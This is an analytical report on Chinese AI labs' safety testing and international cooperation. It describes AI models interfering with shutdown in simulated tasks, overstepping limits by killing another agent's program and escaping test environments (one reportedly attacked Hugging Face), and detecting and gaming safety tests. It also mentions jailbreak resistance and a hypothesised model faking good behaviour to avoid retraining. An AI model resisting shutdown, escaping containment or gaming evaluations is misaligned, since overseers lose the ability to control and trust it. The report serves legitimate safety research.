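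These scores measure the models' capabilities, not what an ordinary user could get from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains that the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Forkast (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks. The practical difference for a would-be attacker was therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

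The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, after the testers gave it initial access. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and UK AISI cautions that such simulations lack the active defenders a real company might have. K3 also broke out of a British government test environment. The US company Frontier Security took this as a sign of insufficient controls. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

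Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the joint assessment. It could reasonably argue that a model so far behind the leaders added little danger. That argument was harder to make for K3's October successor, K3.1 Pro, which did far better on a hacking test even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training.

Chinese open models are also getting closer to the frontier. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did not assume that open models would soon repeat the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a missing safety report will matter much more than it did when Chinese models were a year behind.

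Government testers also have their own interests. When CAISI evaluated the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, it tested software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. Those results help the US government track a competitor, but they provide little evidence of how carefully Moonshot works.

### How well DeepSeek's safeguards hold

The fullest outside assessment of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for. It tested the August version of V4 Pro for cyberattack, biological, chemical, harmful manipulation and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI ran the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

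V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory problems easier to solve.

When testers deliberately tried to get around V4 Pro's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but people who download the weights do not get the guardrails. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that the US research group FAR.AI had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

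This finding exposes a weakness in the release policy that DeepSeek published a week later. V4 Pro would probably fall into the policy's lowest tier in every risk area, because stronger open models exist. DeepSeek could then release it after only a standard assessment. Concordia AI warned that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky to release, especially as open weights.

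The test was mostly independent. Concordia AI designed and ran it, DeepSeek could not change or block the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI also sells consulting and may hope for more work from the labs, though its criticisms do not seem softened to please a client. Concordia AI tested the model only through the API, so it could not examine the training or any tests DeepSeek had run itself.

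DeepSeek gave up control over potentially embarrassing results, which is better evidence of seriousness than signing a pledge. However, the results came out in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the version tested. Tencent's timing was better. In November it worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before launch, when an outside test can still change what a company releases.

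### Shutdown tests and other signs of lost control

Researchers test for loss of control partly by telling an agent in a simulated task that it is about to be shut down, then checking whether it interferes. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes such a test by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash in October, without money or special access from the company. Its shutdown results can be compared with Concordia AI's.

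| Tester and model | Condition | Cases in which the model interfered |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, V4 Pro | No guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI, V4 Pro | With guardrails | 12% |
| Fangcun AI, V4.1 Flash | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI, V4.1 Flash | Explicitly told to allow shutdown | 2% |

The similarity between 40% and 39% is probably a coincidence, since the models and tests differed. The drop in each pair is more informative. Fangcun's model nearly always complied when it had a clear instruction, which suggests it was trying to finish its task rather than to survive. Fangcun's researchers also thought the "drive to finish the job" could override caution. A developer can easily add such an instruction, but someone who downloads the weights may leave it out, and even 12% is a high failure rate for an agent that works on important systems.

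Instructions did not always help. In a separate long task, V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere. Fangcun still found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including blackmail scenarios.

Some faults could be harder to see. A model might infer that its behaviour during training affects later versions, and behave well only to avoid being changed. It would then keep a fault that training should have removed, and none of the content tests for a filing would detect this.

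Concordia AI also tracks many models over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's risk index rises when a model becomes more capable of causing harm and falls when its safety behaviour improves. In an earlier edition, summarised in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, while for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models it spiked early and then fell in some areas.

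In the first 2026 edition, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, after the platform had moved to a new version, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the tests. The May finding fits what Chinese regulators reward, because the content work required of every lab resembles teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests but not teaching it to accept shutdown. The finding also fits commercial incentives, so it is only modest evidence of political influence.

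### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, an AI research lab, found this ability in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

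Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated. Concordia AI also saw frequent recognition, particularly in its shutdown test, and urged care in interpreting the results. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, in which case 40% is too low. It might also treat the scenario as a puzzle and interfere with a shutdown script that it would leave alone in a real company, in which case 40% is too high.

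This makes the labs' own records more valuable. Unlike an outside tester with API access, a developer can watch how its agents behave in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, and can compare versions from different stages of training. A lab that publishes nothing withholds evidence that outsiders cannot get by running more tests.

### More testing than the record shows

The published record understates how much the labs test. DeepSeek reportedly ran frontier tests but published no results, Alibaba has built tools for attacking its own models, and MiniMax must have examined M4 closely to describe what it did. SemiAnalysis also stopped counting on 15 September. Later that autumn, Moonshot reported the effect of removing cyberattack material, Tencent brought in outside testers, and DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks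 China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, and these developments support her view.

However, it would be wrong to assume that the labs do a lot of frontier safety work they don't publish. Content testing is the private testing with the clearest legal and commercial rewards. If labs were also working thoroughly on safeguards and loss of control, and acting on what they found, outside testers should be finding fewer easy failures. This inference is limited, because American models also fail such tests even though American labs publish far more. Still, the outside results give no reason to think that Chinese labs are much safer than their publications suggest.

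The safety results the labs publish can make a model look safer than it is. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper rated R1 safer with the company's risk controls than without them, but most people who download R1 run it without those controls.

The labs may soon be less able to avoid scrutiny by not publishing safety results. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a public safety index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold when someone tries to get around them. Buyers can use it to compare models even if the developers publish nothing. It does not measure whether a model could help make a pathogen or would resist being shut down.

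## Working with foreign labs, researchers and governments

A Chinese lab that wants to show a foreign safety institute an unreleased model, or tell it about an accident, has to consider both the Chinese and American governments. Chinese officials control travel and some technology transfers, and American officials restrict dealings with several Chinese AI organisations. Much of the contact on AI safety is therefore between governments or academics, with little visible involvement from the labs.

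### The US–China dialogue on AI

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* attributes this mainly to the choice of participants, who were diplomats and White House staff without the support of an institution that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

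Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Trade negotiators mainly coordinate it, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. These negotiators already met often, so the dialogue had a stable channel from the start. But according to the same analysis, the talks were likely to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. A trade negotiator may give up progress on safety to get progress on chips.

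The first session took place in September, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". During a state visit to Washington a few days later, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) confirms that the two governments still agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

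The two governments describe even this modest agreement differently. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese ministry's English text still refers to AI. More seriously, the White House did not say what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. That definition would cover a Chinese AI agent that broke into a power company's network, but it might not cover a model that hid its abilities from testers. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

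US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations, expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The clearest result was a narrower agreement on military AI. Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

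The military understanding goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but it places no obligations on DeepSeek or Moonshot. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on managing AI safety. That report is weak evidence, because the next day Bessent mentioned safeguards only for military use. It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

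No single body can speak for China in these talks with both authority and expertise. The CAC, the army and the ministries for industry, planning, science, foreign affairs and state security all have an interest, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The Asia Society roadmap describes a similar gap in Washington. CAISI has the most experience testing models but works with American labs only by voluntary agreement, and in April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark for models' hacking skills, which American officials would find it hard to share with Chinese officials.

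Chinese labs have no known role in this process. A lab wanting to send a warning through the incident channel would have to tell Chinese officials and let them decide whether to pass it on. The lab might keep quiet about a near miss if it expected the news to reach Washington, where it could be used to argue for new restrictions on the company. The channel will therefore work best for accidents too large to hide.

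### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own intergovernmental AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. According to Asia Society, the founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

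WAICO's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", as Ma reports, but its main work is to help developing countries get training and infrastructure. Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years and announced cooperation centres with the South-East Asian and African regional blocs.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for Asia Society, sets out two interpretations of WAICO. The first is that it is a rival to the United Nations, designed to set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that it complements the UN, because its programme closely matches a proposed UN fund for AI skills, data and computing power. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the organisation's work.

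WAICO has little role in frontier safety under either interpretation. The United States is not a member, so the organisation cannot coordinate tests among the world's leading developers. Chinese labs can gain customers through it, since officials who train on Chinese models may later buy them. Supporting WAICO therefore pleases a lab's government and helps its sales without requiring the lab to give up anything for safety.

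### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Academics and former officials represent China in most of the specialist discussion of frontier risk. They work mainly through the China AI Safety and Development Association, the coalition under which Chinese companies renewed their safety commitments in 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

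The idea for the association came from abroad. In November 2023 China attended an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Several Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart, and some spoke in favour of one at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The following month the Party's Third Plenum called for an AI *anquan* supervision system, which some took as a sign of support from top leaders. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The association made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

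The association's public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, are also central figures and are also at Tsinghua. The association's address and telephone number are at the university too. All three people appear genuinely concerned about frontier risk. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

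The association has good connections but little power, and in 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. Even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the member with the most technical skill, has no publicly known legal right to examine unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. A foreign institute that works with the association can reach well-informed people, but it still has to ask each company for access to its models.

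Singer and colleagues think China chose a network because it spared the government from picking a winner among the competing institutions and let it decide later how to regulate. Canada, France and India had already divided the same job among several organisations. A network that mainly represents China abroad also puts no new duties on Chinese developers. The association's name may reflect the same priorities, since "safety" comes before "development" in the English version but after it in the Chinese.

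The government's support probably comes more from wanting to take part in international discussions than from fearing catastrophe. The association's leaders also tend to stay close to official policy. In a newspaper article about the launch, for example, Fu defended open-source models against the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing powerful models could be catastrophic. She conceded that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems.

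### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The participants speak for themselves, so they can agree on much more than governments can.

| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
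| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | International preparation for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers and red lines that countries can verify |

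The Beijing list covers most of what Chinese and Western experts now mean by frontier risk. It was not binding, and the scientists could not check whether a company had crossed a red line. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI built their 2025 framework around red lines, and DeepSeek uses that framework's categories in its December 2026 release policy.

Nobody has documented each step from the Beijing meeting to DeepSeek, and the company could have found similar ideas in American safety policies. Still, the sequence fits Singer and colleagues' argument that safety ideas can cross borders without a treaty once domestic institutions adopt them. This is also the least risky way for a lab to learn from foreigners, because it can adopt a proposal that respected Chinese scientists have already endorsed and doesn't have to meet an American competitor.

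### Contacts between companies

American labs exchange some safety methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four US companies founded in 2023. According to the Asia Society roadmap, Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers through the forum. Chinese and American labs have no publicly known comparable arrangement for sharing methods or accident reports with each other.

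Open weights let companies cooperate without having to arrange it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Kristy Loke writes in Asia Society's collection that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its defence after a proprietary American model refused to help. Zhipu did not need to know about the attack or ask anyone's permission. Open weights would also have helped an attacker who wanted to use GLM-5.2 for hacking.

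Chinese companies can also recruit and make safety commitments abroad. ByteDance is hiring safety researchers in California, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul safety commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Neither step is known to have caused trouble with Beijing. But state investment may make such contacts harder. Graylin found that firms planning to expand abroad often resist government offers to buy shares, because foreign partners may distrust a partly state-owned company. DeepSeek accepted a great deal of state money in 2026, so foreign labs may be warier of it than before.

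### Travel limits and passports

Most of the public evidence on travel limits comes from two news reports in early 2025, both based on unnamed sources. In February, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was urgent. Officials told those who went anyway to report their plans before leaving and, after returning, what they had done and whom they had met. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would detain them as bargaining chips.

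In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding passports. The two reports support each other, but one concerns official advice to an industry and the other control by an employer, perhaps under official pressure. Neither describes a legal ban on travel by all AI researchers.

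Officials have been stricter in at least one later case. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that they had barred two founders of Manus, an AI agent start-up, from leaving China while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. That case concerned foreign ownership, not safety research. It is unclear whether the 2025 advice still applies, and this may vary by company and destination.

Even advice that people can ignore makes safety work harder. A researcher who must tell officials about every meeting will probably be careful about what they discuss, and an American colleague who knows this will be careful too. They can still discuss published papers, but they are less likely to talk about an unpublished method for getting around a model's safeguards, even though such knowledge is useful to share in private.

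The Paris summit illustrates who gets to represent Chinese AI. Fu went there to announce the safety association, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly declined his invitation. His reasons are not public, and he seldom appears at such events. Foreign governments at the summit heard from experts the Chinese government trusted, but not from the head of the lab whose model had alarmed them a month earlier.

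### American obstacles

Much of the distance between Chinese labs and the US comes from the American side. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, saying its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. American suppliers now need a licence to send Zhipu any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the government normally refuses to grant one.

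The US listing of Zhipu does not forbid conversation, and published research is exempt. But an American lab that sent Zhipu an unpublished tool for testing bioweapons knowledge might break the law, so its lawyers would probably advise against it. The United States has also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the safety association. Singapore has worked with the academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses, which suggests that third countries can do some of the work that Americans can't.

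American companies and the US government have also restricted access to American AI. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services. In mid-2026 the US government used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared they might get around the model's safeguards. These measures can prevent theft and misuse, but they also make it harder for Chinese safety researchers to check American claims.

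The most common request from Chinese companies and officials is removal from American blacklists, according to Asia Society. Graylin suggests removing a few less sensitive firms on a trial basis, since Washington could put them back. Washington could also attach a safety condition, such as asking Zhipu to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. This would give a Chinese lab a commercial reason to disclose more, which Beijing has not provided. American critics would object that the company would gain access to technology just for publishing a document.

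Several people at Chinese labs also told Graylin that chip controls damage safety because a lab short of computing power will test less thoroughly. This is plausible, but it also suits companies that want chips. A lab that received more chips could use them all for training. The argument would be more convincing if labs offered to set aside a fixed share of the chips for safety tests and let outsiders check.

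American policy has since moved the other way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump has opposed global AI rules, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A Chinese lab that wanted binding limits on both countries' developers would meet resistance in Washington as well as in Beijing.

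### Calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and other American AI executives called for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls, and Global Times, a Party newspaper, ran a piece arguing that they "actually pose real risks". When Amodei said in December that American companies should not pause unless China did too, the newspaper attributed his position to "self-interest, not safety".

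Ma, writing in the same newspaper, quotes Liu Wei, a Beijing academic, who said such talk applies "zero-sum logic" to risks that all of humanity shares. Liu did not deny the risks, and he welcomed stricter conditions for releasing the most advanced Chinese models. His position, that Chinese companies may slow their own releases for safety but Americans should not decide how fast they go, is consistent but also convenient.

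No leading Chinese lab is publicly known to have endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Some founders may agree with their government, and others may suspect that a pause would preserve the American lead. Any who privately favour a slowdown would also know that the foreign ministry has rejected the idea. The founders' silence could reflect political fear or commercial self-interest, so it is poor evidence of what they believe.

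Within three months of the calls, DeepSeek adopted conditions for publishing its strongest models and MiniMax held back some of M4's abilities. Neither company presented this as a response to Amodei. A Chinese lab can evidently delay or restrict its own model without political trouble, as long as it does not present the decision as joining an American plan.

In a mutual slowdown, each side would want proof that the other had stopped training, and a lab can't provide that by keeping its weights private. Inspectors might have to visit data centres or examine records of chip use, and no Chinese company could agree to American inspections on its own.

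### What a lab can do alone

A Chinese lab's options depend on what it would share and with whom. Some entries below are inferences from the rules, because no lab has publicly tried those options.

| Form of cooperation | Who has to agree | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety methods, test results or a framework | The lab alone | Secrecy rules on state secrets and unfixed software flaws |
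| Let a foreign institute test an unreleased model through an API | Probably the lab alone | Possible official suspicion |
| Give a foreign institute a private copy of the weights | For the largest models, the commerce ministry | Registration now, and probably a licence later |
| Send senior researchers to the United States | Officials, in practice | Travel advice and debriefings |
| Develop unpublished safety tools with a listed company's American partners | The US government | Export licences |
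| Send an alert through the US–China incident channel | The Chinese government | No public definition of an incident |
| Join a verified slowdown | Both governments | Opposition in both capitals |

Under the draft export controls, Moonshot would probably need a licence to send Britain's AI Security Institute the weights of a very large model before launch. API access would not need a licence, but testers could not use it to examine the model's internals.

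Letting a foreign institute test an unreleased model through an API is probably the most useful thing a Chinese lab could do abroad without asking permission. The leading American labs already let CAISI evaluate their models. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 only after its launch, too late to influence whether Moonshot released it. A Chinese lab could give a British or Singaporean institute two weeks with its next model, which would take little computing power.

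The political risk is harder to estimate. China's security minister has warned that foreign agencies mine Chinese data, and his officials might disapprove of a lab that let a foreign government find the weaknesses in its best model. Singapore would probably be a safer partner than Britain, and Britain safer than the United States. Moonshot or Zhipu could also ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory to take part in the tests, which would give officials an observer they trust and the foreign institute an experienced partner.

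## Politics or competition: which explains the labs' behaviour

Chinese labs may do little frontier safety work because officials want other things from them, or because the labs are short of money, chips and time. Either cause would lead to thin safety reports and hurried launches, so a weak record alone doesn't show which is the cause. But the two explanations predict differences in which labs do worst, which kinds of safety work suffer and when labs improve.

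### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | If political demands are the main cause | If competition is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Between Chinese labs | Labs closer to the state do less frontier safety work | Labs with less money and computing power do less |
| Between countries | Chinese labs do worse than foreign labs in a similar market position | Labs in a similar position do about equally badly everywhere |
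| Between kinds of safety work | Labs do well on what officials test and badly on the rest | Labs do well on what customers notice and badly on the rest |
| Over time | Labs improve after official signals | Labs improve after accidents, complaints or moves by rivals |

Politics and competition overlap as causes. Local governments back rival companies, which makes competition fiercer, and American export controls are one reason chips are scarce. National ambition and commercial rivalry have been hard to separate from the start. When ChatGPT appeared, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, which had announced a national AI plan five years earlier. Labs then rushed to build their own models, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts.

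A lab may also do little safety testing because its models are less capable. If a model is far behind the frontier, its developer has less reason to worry about bioweapons, whatever political or commercial pressure it faces.

### Start-ups and large groups

SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases. It also found that start-ups disclose more than the large technology groups, which can better afford to test, so a lack of money does not easily explain why so few results are published. The pattern fits the political explanation better, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have dealt with regulators for longer and have state shareholders in some of their units.

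The size of the gap is unclear, because China Economic Review and other press reports on the count give totals but no company figures. Several other differences between the two kinds of company could also explain the gap.

- **Number of releases.** Suppose a large group and a start-up each publish safety results for half of their major models. The group has 20 major models among 200 releases, and the start-up has 10 among 40. The group's disclosure rate is then 5% and the start-up's 12.5%, although they are equally open about the models that matter.
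- **Age.** The count begins in 2021, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun only started in 2023. The groups' totals can include early models from a time when few developers anywhere published safety results.
- **Open weights.** A lab that publishes weights usually publishes a technical report with them, which is a natural place for a safety score. ByteDance seldom publishes the weights of its main models.
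- **Foreign customers.** MiniMax earns much of its revenue abroad, where business customers are more likely to ask for test results.

State ties do not divide the companies into clear categories either. Local government funds held about 14.6% of Zhipu after its listing, far more than the 1% stakes in units of the large groups. A proper comparison would match companies by size, age and type of model, but nine companies are too few for that.

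According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), on the Russian cybersecurity news site SecurityLab, 16 of the models got their published results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. This pattern fits labs in a hurry to launch better than labs afraid of the political consequences of publishing, which would probably publish nothing. However, it covers only 16 models, and fear could still explain why hundreds of others have no published results.

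Only three of the nine launch documents covered cyberattack or biological abilities, and the one for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have advanced fastest, but 93% of them had no published result, compared with 94.9% of all releases. Labs therefore do not seem to disclose much more about the models that most need testing.

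### How Chinese labs compare with foreign ones

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison across countries. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4 is an A, and a score near zero is an F.

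| Company | Country | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
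| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. But the American companies' grades span two points, so a company's nationality doesn't predict its grade well.

The gap almost disappears without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the strongest models. The other three foreign companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77, about the same as the Chinese labs, though none of them answers to the Communist Party. This is the best evidence for the competition explanation, because American and European companies that are trying to catch up also seem to neglect safety.

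But the comparison varies by type of safety work, which the averages don't show. When the letter grades are converted into points, the Chinese labs score about 1.1 points higher than these three foreign companies on current harms and about 0.7 lower on risk assessment. All three Chinese labs did better on current harms than on risk assessment, while Anthropic was the only one of the six foreign companies to do so.

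The political explanation predicts this pattern. The current-harms grade depends partly on whether models refuse harmful requests, which resembles what Chinese regulators test. The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, which the regulators do not require. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Chinese regulation may therefore raise the first grade and leave the second low, so its effects partly cancel out in the overall score.

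Some of the pattern may come from how the index works. The current-harms grade also takes account of reported incidents, and a freer press finds more of them. The information-sharing grade has the opposite bias because half of its ten indicators concern outside initiatives that Chinese companies have less reason to join, such as reporting to the G7, signing a European code or answering the institute's own survey. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to reduce such biases.

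Among the Chinese labs, DeepSeek scored lowest when it had little or no state investment, and Zhipu, which has local government shareholders, narrowly scored highest. This is the opposite of what the political explanation predicts, although three companies are too few to establish a pattern. DeepSeek's grade also predates its release policy and the outside assessment it commissioned, both of which address weaknesses the reviewers identified.

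Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. It reported a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's refusals. It had tested whether it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had run a live emergency drill, but had not commissioned independent dangerous-capability tests before release. Regulators and business customers would both value the work Zhipu had done, so that work doesn't help show whether politics or competition explains the labs' behaviour.

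Zhipu also said it had an internal plan for controlling very advanced AI but had not published it because the field was changing quickly. The reviewers described a strategy of deferring to government guidance on such systems as "complete passivity". Deference is a subtler political effect than fear, because a lab may not write its own rules if it expects the state to do so.

American companies have had stronger legal reasons to write safety frameworks. All five had published one, and the institute notes that they updated them as American and European compliance deadlines approached. At the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause development, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Competition can evidently weaken safety commitments even without pressure from Beijing.

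### Political pressure on American labs

American labs face political demands too. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop its objections to its models being used for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The designation lets the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from defence work, and the company lost its contract there.

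The government made the designation under two different rules, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August a judge in California called one version "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

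Anthropic gave up government favour and revenue for a principle, and no leading Chinese lab is publicly known to have done the same. The dispute was about military use rather than frontier risk, so it does not show that American labs would make the same sacrifice to test a model for longer.

Trump also attacked a proposal to slow AI development that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, made in September. He denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that America keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", not new guardrails (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Chinese state media called the same proposal an American containment strategy (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Labs in both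 countries therefore heard that slowing down would help the other side.

American and Chinese labs differ mainly in what they can do about government pressure. Anthropic sued the government, won one case, and kept criticising official policy and selling to other customers. A Chinese founder who publicly rejected a demand from the security ministry would have to consider what happened to Jack Ma, and no leading Chinese lab is publicly known to have sued a regulator over such a dispute.

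Staff and journalists also have more room to expose problems in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, but none of the three Chinese companies in the index has. Still, American protection is far from complete. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The index records no whistleblower cases at DeepSeek or Zhipu, but staff there may have had complaints and no safe way to raise them.

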